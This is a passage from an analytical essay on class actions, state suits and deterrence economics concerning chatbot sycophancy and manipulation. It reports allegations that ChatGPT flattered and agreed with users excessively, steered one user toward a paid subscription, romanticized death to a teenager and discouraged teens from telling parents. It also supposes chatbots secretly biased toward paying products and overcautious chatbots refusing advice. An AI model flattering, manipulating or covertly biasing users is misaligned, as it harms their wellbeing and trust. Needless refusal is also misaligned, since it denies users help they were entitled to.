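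A court can often decide a case without an explanation of why the model behaved as it did. Plaintiffs in a negligence case have to show that the company was careless and that this caused their harm, but they don't have to identify which numbers in the model led to its behavior. Releasing a chatbot without testing for a known fault may be enough to show carelessness.

The explanation matters more when a judge orders the company to fix the problem. A company that doesn't know the cause might train the chatbot to avoid obviously flattering phrases and leave subtler flattery in place. Something like this happened with the travel-booking chatbot that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained. An order that only banned a list of phrases would make that outcome more likely.

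### What stays hidden

Much of what plaintiffs learn never reaches the public. Courts let companies seal trade secrets and private information, and both sides often agree to seal far more. The publishers say in their motion that an OpenAI witness admitted something important about the company's ability to search its data, but the admission is blacked out in many places. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the deposition is largely redacted in the public documents. If a sealed file showed that training on ratings makes chatbots manipulative, other companies, researchers and users could not learn from it.

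Settlements can prevent even the plaintiffs from learning what a company did. Snap and TikTok were also defendants in K.G.M.'s case but settled before the trial, so their executives didn't have to testify before the jury. A chatbot company with embarrassing A/B tests would have a strong reason to settle before handing them over. The plaintiffs' lawyers might accept, since they could get paid without the risk and expense of continuing, but a settlement could be the worst outcome for users who want to know what the chatbot did to them.

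The Times has spent more than $28 million on its AI lawsuits, according to O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*. Spending that much would use up 70% of the $40 million that the kettle buyers' lawyer might earn, and the lawyer would have to pay it before knowing whether there would be a fee.

Some evidence no longer exists by the time anyone asks for it. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, some of them after Wang ordered it to stop in May 2025. They also say OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations they had selected for the sample, partly because it had deleted the originals. This, they say, left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online. They accuse the company of concealing a separate set of 78 million conversations from which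 it had already removed personal details. OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

Whether or not these allegations are true, a user's request is a good reason to delete a conversation. Users had deleted many of the missing conversations or held them in temporary chats. These conversations may also be the ones that matter most in a manipulation case, since people are more likely to delete a chat about a personal matter, such as a breakup, than a routine one. A sample without them could make a chatbot look safer than it is.

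If a company destroys digital records that it should have kept, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume that they were unfavorable to the company, but only after finding that it meant to deprive the other side of them. The duty to preserve records begins only when a company can foresee a lawsuit, so one that routinely deletes conversations after 30 days has usually done nothing wrong. When manipulation is too subtle for anyone to complain about, the company may not foresee a lawsuit until most of the evidence has been deleted.

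### Why a company might stop looking

A company can most easily keep a document from a jury by never writing it. Suppose a company would owe $100 million if it lost a suit over its chatbot's flattery. Without an internal study of the problem, plaintiffs have a 5% chance of winning, so the expected cost is $5 million. With a study that found the problem, their chance rises to 25%, and the jury doubles the award to punish the company for knowing, as K.G.M.'s jury did. That raises the expected cost to $50 million. A company that was profiting from the flattery would therefore expect to save $45 million by not doing the study. A company that was going to fix the flattery anyway might still want the study, because an early fix would prevent most of the harm and most of the claims.

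Meta's abandoned study with Nielsen shows how this could work, whatever Meta's reason for stopping it. The research helped the plaintiffs who later sued Meta, while a competitor that had never studied the question had no such document to hand over. Plaintiffs' lawyers would also quote research like Anthropic's study of disempowering conversations and OpenAI's estimates of emotional attachment. Both companies published their results voluntarily, and a cautious lawyer might advise them not to do so again.

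The law deals with a similar problem when companies repair a product. Under the federal rules of evidence, plaintiffs generally can't use a later repair to prove that a company was negligent, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. Some lawyers have argued for a similar privilege for internal studies, but most courts have been unwilling to recognize one. Such a privilege would have kept some of the most useful documents from the jury in K.G.M.'s case.

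Another approach is to increase companies' liability for faults they didn't know about. Negligence covers what a company should have known, so plaintiffs can argue that a careful company would have tested for sycophancy after April 2025, when the whole industry saw what could happen. This works for well-known faults but is less useful for manipulation that nobody has described yet, because it is hard to blame a company for failing to test for it.

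A legislature or a settlement could also take the decision away from the company by requiring tests or an outside auditor, as Meta's settlement with the states does. How well this works would depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditor. In the sample studied by Dyck and colleagues, half of the accounting firms that exposed a client's fraud lost that client within the year, compared with about 15% of firms that had a fraudulent client but did not expose the fraud.

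## Whether the threat of collective suits changes company behaviour

Most companies that bias a chatbot will probably never face a lawsuit over it. Collective litigation can protect their users only if the possibility of a suit changes how those companies behave, an effect lawyers call general deterrence.

### What a company can expect to pay

Kalven and Rosenfield (1941), in *The Contemporary Function of the Class Suit*, were early advocates of using private suits this way. According to *Class Actions in the Administrative State*, they connected two problems: many people have claims too small to bring, and public agencies have a limited capacity to enforce the law for them. The economics came later. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), Gary Becker treated a penalty as a price that a rational offender discounts by the chance of escaping it. For a company facing a class action, the calculation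 is:

*expected payment = chance of detection × chance of losing or settling × sum paid*

Suppose the kettle lean costs users $200 million and an outsider has a 10% chance of detecting it. If it is detected, suppose the company has a 50% chance of losing or settling, in which case it pays 10% of the harm, or $20 million. The expected payment is 0.10 × 0.50 × $20 million, which is $1 million. If the company gained only a tenth of what its users lost, it would gain $20 million, leaving an expected net gain of $19 million.

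Shareholders recover 2% to 3% of their losses in securities class actions, according to *Private Enforcement of Securities Laws and Financial Reporting Choices* (Hopkins, 2012), so a 10% recovery is not especially pessimistic.

To make the expected payment equal the harm, the damages *D* have to satisfy 0.10 × 0.50 × *D* = $200 million, so *D* is $4 billion. In general, a court would have to multiply the harm by:

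*multiplier = 1 ÷ (chance of detection × chance of losing or settling)*

Here the multiplier is 20, and the resulting damages are 200 times the $20 million the company would otherwise have paid. The aim is to make the company pay for the harm rather than give up its gain, because a company whose product does more good than harm should be able to pay for the harm and keep selling it.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, apply this reasoning to awards that exceed the plaintiff's loss. They argue that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily add punitive damages if and only if the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. American courts instead consider how badly the defendant behaved, a requirement that Calandrillo (2012) considers unjustified on economic grounds. If flattery emerged from training, the company is likely to escape liability, so the economic argument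 for a multiplier is strong. But a court would probably refuse to apply one because nobody intended any harm. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensatory award will rarely be constitutional. A multiplier of 20 would exceed that limit, since the punitive damages would be 19 times the compensatory award.

A fixed sum per user can be just as far off in the other direction. The table assumes 100 million users and the same 5% chance of having to pay.

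| Rule | Payment if the company loses or settles | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the harm | $20 million | $1 million |
| All of the harm | $200 million | $10 million |
| 20 times the harm, or $40 per user | $4 billion | $200 million |
| $1,000 per user | $100 billion | $5 billion |

If manipulation does $2 of harm per user and the company has a 5% chance of having to pay, damages of $40 per user make its expected payment equal to the harm. At $1,000 per user, the company expects to pay 25 times the harm. The right sum depends on the chance of paying. If a better auditing method raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, the chance of paying would rise to 25% and the right sum would fall to $8. No sum works on a developer that can't pay it. At a 5% chance of paying, a developer with $50 million in assets has an expected loss of at most $2.5 million, whatever damages the statute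 sets.

Simard (2014), in *A View from Within the Fortune 500*, adds the cost of defending the case to the calculation. If a defence costs $30 million and the company has a 10% chance of needing one, the expected cost rises by $3 million, three times the expected damages under the weakest rule in the table. But an honest company that plaintiffs wrongly suspect also has to pay for a defence. The Manhattan Institute (2013), a think tank critical of class actions, argues that these suits deter little because courts treat innocent companies hardly better than guilty ones.

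The logic of this objection is sound, whether or not courts are that bad at telling companies apart. Lawsuits deter a company only to the extent that it expects to pay more if it cheats than if it behaves well. Suppose damages are $4 billion, and a company with a biased chatbot has a 5% chance of paying them. An honest company has a 2% chance, because experts disagree about what an honest chatbot would recommend. Bias then adds only $120 million to the expected payment, which is less than the harm it causes, and the honest company expects to pay $80 million despite doing nothing wrong.

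### What researchers have measured

In *Do Class Actions Deter Wrongdoing?*, Fitzpatrick (2022) reviews the evidence and concludes that they do. Fitzpatrick is a law professor who defends class actions, and an endowment from the trial lawyers' association helped pay for the paper.

The evidence is strongest for specific deterrence, which means stopping a company that plaintiffs have already caught. Fitzpatrick examined every federal class settlement over two years and found that almost a quarter required the defendant to change its behaviour. In one example, which is close to the kettle case, banks had processed customers' debit card payments in the order that produced the most overdraft fees, instead of the order in which customers made them. Several settlements banned the practice, but critics reply that banks invented other fees.

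Fitzpatrick found five studies of class actions that supported general deterrence. In the oldest, from 1981, three economists compared the markup on a loaf of white bread in different parts of the United States between 1965 and 1976 with the budget of the federal antitrust division. Until 1972 a bigger budget made no difference, but after that, markups were lower when the budget was bigger. The economists concluded that bakers had begun to fear the private class actions that followed government cases, since those settled for almost ten times the government's fines. However, markups are only an indirect measure of price fixing, and federal price controls and a jump in wheat prices in the early 1970s could each have affected bakers' margins.

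The other four studies concern securities fraud. Two found that some foreign companies told investors less after a 2010 Supreme Court ruling protected them from American shareholder suits. Another found that companies at higher risk of a suit disclosed more, and that the gap narrowed once regulators required everyone to disclose the same things. The last found that companies manipulated their earnings less after shareholders sued a neighboring company or a competitor for doing so.

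Fitzpatrick writes in the summary that all the class action studies agree, but the paper mentions one that doesn't. That study found more disclosure in Canada than in the United States, although American securities law is tougher. Fitzpatrick reasonably gives it less weight because countries differ in too many other ways.

### Rulings as natural experiments

The nearest thing to an experiment is a court ruling that suddenly makes suits harder to bring against some companies but not others. Hopkins used a 1999 decision by the federal appeals court for the western states, including Silicon Valley. The decision required shareholders to plead specific facts suggesting "deliberate recklessness" before they could obtain any documents. It surprised companies because the court had been among the easiest for plaintiffs. Over 85% of these suits end up where the company has its headquarters, so companies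 based elsewhere could serve as a comparison group.

Before the ruling, western companies at high risk of a suit reported revenue more cautiously than similar companies elsewhere. Afterwards this difference disappeared, and western companies became more likely to restate their accounts (publicly correct earlier figures). The published version, *Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?* (2018), again found a relative increase in restatements.

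The obvious weakness is that in 1999 the internet bubble gave Silicon Valley companies other reasons to exaggerate revenue. Franke, Huang and Li (2021) point out in *Securities Law Precedents, Litigation Risk, and Misreporting* that three other appeals courts also ruled on accounting cases that year, so the comparison group was changing too.

Franke and colleagues used 438 appeals court rulings from 1996 to 2018 to score each court's leniency, counting the dismissals it had upheld and subtracting those it had reversed. Three additional lenient rulings on accounting, or one standard deviation, raised by 22.65% the odds that a company in the court's region would misreport. That takes the share of companies misreporting from 9.8% to roughly 12%. The effect appeared only where managers' intent was ambiguous. Leniency made no difference to clear fraud, perhaps because managers expected to lose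 those cases anyway.

This is the best evidence that companies respond to the threat of class actions, and the size of the effect is plausible. But the researchers identified misreporting from later restatements, so they missed any that nobody corrected. Chatbot companies have no equivalent duty to publish corrections to their past advice.

Class waivers would make a more relevant experiment because they affect ordinary consumers. If class actions had been restraining companies, those with waivers would probably have treated customers worse after the Supreme Court strengthened the waivers in 2011. *Sticky Arbitration Clauses* (2014) studied the aftermath, but it measured which businesses used arbitration clauses, not how they treated customers. Some businesses had not adopted a clause, either because they preferred court for reasons such as a fuller right of appeal or because standard contracts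 are slow to change.

In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency, issued a rule that would have stopped banks and lenders from using arbitration clauses to block class actions. Congress repealed it before it took effect. James Tierney, a law professor, studied the share prices of 47 affected companies around 11 events that made the rule more or less likely. Consumer Finance Monitor's *New Study Suggests Investors Place Significant Value on Arbitration Clauses* (2026) reports that prices generally moved as expected, most strongly when the Senate voted for repeal. Consumer Finance Monitor is published by a law firm that helped pioneer class waivers and was pleased with the result.

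Investors evidently thought that waivers save companies money, but share prices don't show whether they expected the waivers to block valid claims, baseless ones or both. If the savings come from blocking baseless claims, the study has no bearing on deterrence.

Illinois's biometric privacy law, which covers data such as fingerprints and face scans, has changed twice in ways that could help researchers. In 2019, a court ruled that plaintiffs don't have to show actual harm. They can claim $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless one, according to Edgeworth Economics' *Analyzing Biometric Data Privacy Class Action Settlements*. In August 2024, the state began to count violations per person instead of per scan. For an employee who clocked in and out by fingerprint 500 times, the employer's potential liability for negligence fell from $500,000 to $1,000. Lawsuits filed under the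 law fell from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025, according to TMA News' *Illinois' Biometric Law Update leads to Dramatic Drop in Lawsuit Filings*.

Those figures show that lawyers respond to incentives, but not whether companies became more careful after 2019 or less careful after 2024. Analysis Group, an economics consultancy, has examined more than 900 federal cases under the law, but it too studied lawsuits rather than company behaviour. Most of the disputes also concern workplaces rather than consumers. Bloomberg Law's *Most Illinois Biometric Privacy Suits Hit Employers, Study Finds* (2023) reports that an industry group reviewed 677 filings and attributed 88% to workplace timekeeping.

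Companies seem to have noticed Illinois's biometric privacy law. In Analysis Group's *Biometric Information Privacy Laws, Uncertainty, and Consumer Experience*, Anja Lambrecht says that the risk of several violations per person made companies more cautious. Sony doesn't sell its robot dog aibo in Illinois, and *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies* (2022) cites a page explaining why. But an expert's opinion and one product's absence don't measure how much the law changed company behaviour.

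None of these studies measures whether the threat of class actions reduces consumer deception. The closest evidence comes from securities law, where a company's accounts are public, auditors check them, and the fall in its share price measures the loss.

Chatbots could be easier to study than banks. A researcher could ask several chatbots the same shopping questions every month and see whether their recommendations changed after a large verdict, or after a court refused to enforce one company's class waiver. The researcher would have to start recording the answers before the verdict or ruling.

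### What company lawyers see coming

A threat can't influence a decision if nobody anticipates it. Simard asked the chief lawyer of every Fortune 500 company, by questionnaire, how well they had foreseen the small-claims class actions their companies later faced, and received 49 replies.

| Type of suit | High ability to foresee it | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel legal theory or unproven facts | 10% | 15% | 75% |
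| Argued before but unresolved | 31% | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Well developed in earlier cases | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Fitzpatrick cites the top row as good news because a quarter of the lawyers found even novel suits at least moderately foreseeable. But only 20 people answered that question, so a quarter is five lawyers.

Simard also found that 84% of the companies facing a well-developed type of suit had already faced an earlier version of a similar dispute. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because the question went only to companies that were still being sued. It leaves out any company that changed its conduct after one suit and was not sued again. The suits could also have concerned the same past behaviour. A better test is whether following competitors' lawsuits closely helped a company avoid its own. Simard found no significant difference, but with 16 companies in one group and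 33 in the other, the survey could have detected only a very large one.

Experiments on individuals have produced conflicting results. Simard describes one in which more than 700 law students said how likely they were to do various risky things. Students who had read that they might have to pay damages were as willing to take the risks as those who had read that there was no liability. In the other experiment, people played 30 rounds of a game in which they could contribute to a common fund or keep their money. Contributions declined when a player could claim damages only for their own loss, but held steady when the player could claim for the whole group's loss. The second result supports class actions, but a corporation with a legal department may behave differently from both the students and the players.

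A suit over a chatbot's flattery would belong in the top row of the table. Courts might need a decade of cases to reach the bottom row, and by then companies may train chatbots quite differently.

### Models that change faster than courts

The suit over Google's app tracking is on appeal after six years. A company that replaced its chatbot every six months would go through 12 models in that time.

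A court order to correct a model would come too late, after the model had been retired, but the company would still owe damages for what the model did. The delay weakens that threat. If the company discounts future costs by 10% a year, $1 million due in six years counts as about $560,000 today. The managers who approved the model may also have left by then. Fitzpatrick replies that companies can tie executives' pay to later results, for example with stock that vests over time. That helps if the stock vests slowly enough, but grants commonly vest over about four years. Executives and directors also rarely pay with their own money. Hopkins puts their personal share of securities settlements at about 0.4%.

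Plaintiffs might also need separate evidence for each of the 12 models. If the lean was strong in one version and absent in the next, the company could argue that users of different versions don't belong in one class. This gives plaintiffs another reason to target upstream conduct, such as training on users' ratings, which can continue from one model to the next.

### Whether liability makes a developer look

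The deterrence model assumes that someone weighs the costs before acting. In Simard's example, the prospect of paying for a crash may persuade an attentive driver to stop at a yellow light, but not one who is daydreaming. A developer whose training process accidentally produces flattery resembles the daydreaming driver, except that it can decide beforehand to set up a system that alerts it to the problem.

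Whether it pays a company to audit a new model for unintended leans depends on the size of the threat. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model has an unintended lean that would cause $200 million in harm, and that a $500,000 audit would find it in time to fix it. If the company expects to pay $1 million for such a lean, the audit saves it $200,000 on average, which is less than the audit costs, so a company that cared only about money would skip it. With damages at 20 times the harm, the audit saves $40 million on average. Liability can therefore make a developer check for unintended leans, but ordinary damages may be much too small to do so.

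This works only if the company intends to fix what it finds, because a company that profits from the lean has a reason not to measure it. Such a company might also make itself harder to sue. Lavie argues in *The Malleability of Collective Litigation* (2012) that companies can do this before any harm occurs. Wal-Mart benefited from leaving pay decisions to local managers, and other companies can vary their contracts or give customers different information in conversation.

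A chatbot company could try to prevent a class action by varying its hidden instructions from user to user and say, perhaps truthfully, that people like personalization. The threat of a suit would then have changed its behaviour without making its advice more honest. Lavie suggests that judges make the company justify any practice that prevents a collective suit. This rule would be sensible here, although a chatbot company could nearly always offer a commercial reason.

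### Insurers and investors

A company renews its insurance every year or so, long before most class actions end. An insurer worried about many suits could require sycophancy tests, charge more to companies that refuse, or exclude such claims from the policy.

However, insurance can weaken deterrence. As Simard explains, an insurer spreads the cost of one company's conduct over all the companies it insures, so that company no longer bears the full cost. An insurer avoids this only if it can tell risky companies from safe ones. If it can't distinguish a biased chatbot from an unbiased one, both companies pay the same premium and neither gains by testing. Insurers usually learn what is risky from past claims, and diffuse manipulation has produced hardly any. California law doesn't let insurers cover willful wrongs, so insurance there is more relevant to flattery that emerged from training than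 to bias that a manager ordered.

Investors can react within hours, and Tierney's results suggest that they price in class actions years before any verdict. In the study by Franke and colleagues, share prices fell by an average of 1.92% over the three days around a restatement, but by 0.4 percentage points less where courts were one standard deviation more lenient. That difference directly measures how much investors worry about suits.

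But investors also like the commissions. As long as the AI's bias toward products that pay them stays hidden, it raises earnings, and shareholders will reward the managers responsible. Shareholders will start to restrain those managers only once they suspect that the profits won't last.

Bad publicity may deter companies more than damages do. Fitzpatrick cites several studies in which the harm to a company's reputation deterred more than the penalty did. If a suit drove away 2% of the kettle chatbot's 100 million users and each was worth $20 a year, the company would lose $40 million annually, twice the one-time payment of $20 million assumed earlier. This might be a reason to pay users directly instead of giving the money to charity, since people who receive a payment learn what the company did. Gold (2016), in *Compensation's Role in Deterrence*, also challenges the standard view that deterrence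 depends only on the total paid and not on who receives it.

### Too little deterrence and too much

Stronger liability does not always make products safer. Viscusi and Moore, cited in Fitzpatrick's notes, found that industries facing more product liability spent more on product research, but that the effect may shrink or reverse when liability grows too large. Viscusi also found that punitive damages had no effect on the number of chemical accidents. In medicine, some studies link weaker malpractice law to more deaths, while others find no difference. Weaker liability also tends to reduce spending on patients, though some of that spending may only have protected doctors from lawsuits.

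Fear of collective suits could also make a chatbot company overcautious, like doctors who practice defensive medicine. The company could refuse to recommend any product, add heavy warnings to every answer or tell everyone to consult a professional. If honest shopping advice saves each of 100 million users $5 a year, a company that stopped giving it would cost them $500 million a year. That is more than twice the harm from slanted advice that costs them $200 million a year.

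The danger of very large damages depends on what a company has to give up to avoid them. Such damages would do little collateral harm if they punished secret commissions, because a manager can easily tell whether the company takes them, and only the company and its partners would lose much if it stopped. Flattery is harder to define, since a chatbot that encourages a nervous beginner may be doing what it should. If every excessive compliment cost $1,000, companies would have good reason to make their chatbots cold. Ordinary negligence damages for releasing a model without testing it for sycophancy would be a safer way to put pressure on companies, provided the damages were at least as large as the cost of the tests.

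## Lawsuits over chatbot behaviour so far

People have already sued over flattery by chatbots, but they allege much worse harm than small financial losses. Families suing in California say that ChatGPT's tendency to agree too readily contributed to suicides, and nine US states cite the same tendency as evidence that OpenAI manipulates its users. Proposed class actions against chatbot companies could in theory cover millions of small losses, but they are mostly about privacy and subscriptions.

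### Individuals who allege grave harm

In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI from four California counties as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. Each plaintiff still has to prove what ChatGPT did to them or their relative. OpenAI supported coordination, but two plaintiffs opposed it, including the father of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

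The plaintiffs all allege that GPT-4o is a defective product, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents many of them. In their petition, they allege that OpenAI designed the chatbot to make people depend on it through several features that worked together: ChatGPT remembered intimate details from earlier conversations, imitated human empathy, affirmed whatever the user felt, kept prompting for another reply and was available at any hour.

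One of the plaintiffs, Allan Brooks, spent weeks discussing mathematics with ChatGPT, which told him he had broken modern cryptography. A former OpenAI safety researcher examined the logs and found that the chatbot had agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). ChatGPT also told Brooks he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory, and he bought one. Other users may have upgraded after similar encouragement, and each would have lost a small, known amount of money. But Brooks and the other plaintiffs sued over psychological harm.

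By December 1, 2026, the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of the newest, a father in Lebanon alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor to his 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib, raised existential ideas unprompted and romanticized death. The father says in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Read alone, any one of those messages might have looked like part of a harmless chat about ancient Greece.

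The reported rulings so far are about organizing the cases. For example, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman chose the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in the cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. The biggest open question is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. A company can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful, but a service provider is generally liable only for carelessness. The families have also sued for negligence, so losing on this question wouldn't end their cases.

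Rulings elsewhere have been mixed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion app after her son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her treat the app as a product, as long as her claims concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a ruling less favorable to plaintiffs. A federal court in New York dismissed claims about addictive platform design because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury. That rule would exclude nearly everyone whom a chatbot had harmed only by flattering them into a bad decision.

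The California cases also don't cover milder harm. The first plaintiffs said ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, so 33 suits amount to about one for every 21 million. Lawyers can afford to bring these cases because the potential damages for a death or a breakdown are large. Someone whom GPT-4o encouraged to send one regrettable message is unlikely to find a lawyer. OpenAI could settle every case and train ChatGPT to respond better to suicidal users without making it less flattering to everyone else.

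However, the plaintiffs may find evidence that matters to those other users. To prove that GPT-4o's design was defective, they need to find out how OpenAI trained it and what the company's staff knew about sycophancy. The answers would be the same for everyone who used the model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, the same month the court coordinated the cases, so a court order can no longer improve the model for those other users.

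### Proposed class actions

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that a mother and her two children proposed a class action in October 2026 over how OpenAI acquires children's data. A month earlier, two ChatGPT users accused the company of misleading people about the privacy of their chats. They alleged that people at outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

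The table puts these alongside other proposed class actions involving chatbots.

| Company | Alleged wrong | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Acquiring children's data | Filed October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Letting outsiders read chats without consent | Filed September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Breaking California's wiretapping and recording laws | Filed May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Giving subscribers less usage than it advertised | Narrowed but going ahead, November 2026 |
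| xAI | Renewing subscriptions automatically | Judge refused to send it to arbitration, October 2026 |
| Microsoft | Raising the price of ChatGPT by limiting OpenAI's choice of cloud computing | Antitrust claim dismissed, September 2026 |
| Google | Using Gemini to track private emails, chats and video calls | Dismissed in July 2026, but the plaintiffs could try again |

No plaintiff in these seven suits asks a court to decide whether a chatbot's answers manipulated people, though someone may have filed such a class action without attracting much notice. The lawyers in these cases chose easier issues, such as privacy promises and advertised usage limits, which a court can check once for everyone.

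The suit over human review could make manipulation harder to find. Automated classifiers miss some kinds of manipulation, and people who read real chats can catch those mistakes. If the plaintiffs win, OpenAI could ask users for clearer consent, and it would still have plenty of conversations to check if many people agreed. It could also decide that human review was too risky and cut back on it, which would give users more privacy but leave the company knowing less about how its chatbot was affecting them.

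### Florida's case against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant too. Much of it concerns suicides, mass shootings and bad medical advice, but one part comes close to describing diffuse manipulation.

According to that part of the complaint, OpenAI profits when ChatGPT agrees with people. Agreement and apparent sympathy keep users talking, longer conversations give the company more training data, and heavy users buy more expensive subscriptions. The complaint says ChatGPT's use of "I", its emotional language and its suggestions for what to discuss next all serve the same purpose. It calls sycophancy a feature that OpenAI designed to manipulate users.

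OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update suggests the flattery was an accident. That account and the state's complaint could both be partly right, since a company that judges its product by how much people use it might keep a tendency nobody planned. But the complaint's section on flattery cites no internal OpenAI document showing that anyone chose flattery to increase use. The state would have to find that evidence in discovery.

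Some of its published evidence is also weak. The complaint cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Yes is the right answer to many questions, such as whether the chatbot can fix a paragraph, so the ratio means little unless we know how often an honest chatbot would have agreed. The complaint also cites the link between heavy use and loneliness in the experiment by Fang and colleagues, but that link doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone lonely.

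In a survey of teenagers, 23% of those who used chatbots said they had felt manipulated or pressured by one. This suggests that some manipulation is noticeable, but a survey can't measure how many teenagers were manipulated without noticing.

### Why a state doesn't need an injured user

Florida relies mainly on its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, under which a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. The state therefore doesn't have to find a person who believed a particular statement or prove what they would otherwise have done. The attorney general can also sue under the law in the public interest, and a civil penalty punishes the company for breaking the law instead of compensating a victim.

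Florida's lawsuit avoids several problems that kettle buyers would face. A state suing in its own courts doesn't have to meet the federal standing requirement or certify a class. Florida also didn't agree to ChatGPT's terms, so the class waiver in those terms doesn't bind it.

Proof of injury still matters for some of Florida's claims. To show that a practice was unfair, the state has to prove that the practice caused substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that its benefits didn't outweigh. Florida's courts took this test from the Federal Trade Commission, which said in 1980 that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The kettle example fits this test well, because the buyers couldn't reasonably avoid a bias they didn't know about, and together they lost $200 million. The company might argue that its chatbot saves people more than $2 each, but it could have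 provided the same savings without the bias. To win damages for negligence or a defective design, the state would also have to prove that OpenAI caused actual harm.

Florida can ask for up to $10,000 per violation if OpenAI knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total depends on what the judge counts as a violation. If the judge counted one for each of 1 million users in Florida, the maximum would be $10 billion. If the judge instead counted each misleading advertisement and found 50, the maximum would be $500,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI.

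The complaint asks for an order to stop the unlawful practices, along with penalties and damages. More specifically, it asks that OpenAI be required to get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13, and to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn about them. It doesn't specifically ask the court to make OpenAI measure or reduce sycophancy. If Florida won only the order about warnings, OpenAI could tell users that ChatGPT tends to agree with them and leave the chatbot unchanged. A similar warning was enough for Google to continue collecting data after the Rodriguez verdict.

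### Eight more states, a Canadian province and a subpoena

Kentucky sued the companion-app maker Character.AI in a complaint that Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* called a template for other states. Later, on October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. The eight states have the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. Courts in nine states, including Florida, will consider many of the same claims, so OpenAI could win in one state and lose in another.

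The states' main charge is that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe without good reason. They also accuse it of falsely presenting the chatbot as trustworthy and reliable. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026).

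Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) predicts that the cases will depend on whether judges and juries think OpenAI told the truth about its product. If so, users' conversations with ChatGPT would mainly be evidence that OpenAI's safety claims were false. Proving that is easier than proving how flattery affected each user, but the approach is less useful against a company that promised very little. Against such a company, a state could try to argue that hidden flattery is itself a deceptive practice.

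The eight states want financial penalties and changes to ChatGPT. They have also asked the courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. A judge would find that order very hard to enforce, since researchers don't agree on how to test for such alignment.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 over a school shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge. Like the California cases, the suit arose from a tragedy that everyone could see.

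An investigation by 42 states could be more useful for detecting hidden manipulation. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reports that New York's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena on the group's behalf in June 2026. The subpoena demands records on advertising and how the company keeps users engaged, and details about sycophancy and the treatment of minors and older people. A state with subpoena power can read a company's files before deciding whether to sue, which private plaintiffs can't do.

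If advertising had biased ChatGPT's recommendations, a subpoena like this might uncover the bias before any shopper suspected it. But an attorney general would first have to decide to investigate. Attorneys general have limited staff and most of them are elected, so they are likely to put children's deaths ahead of shoppers paying slightly too much for products such as kettles. Politics could influence their choices too. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, although the larger investigation involves many more states.

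### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders. It also says that no system can be perfect. In August 2026, it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The company says it wants to work with the states on policies that cover the whole AI industry instead of a single company.

OpenAI's legal defence is clearer in a separate federal suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it couldn't have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. This is a reasonable defence when one user out of hundreds of millions commits a crime, since a company can't predict what each user will do. It would be much weaker in a case about flattery, because a company can easily test how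 often its chatbot flatters people.

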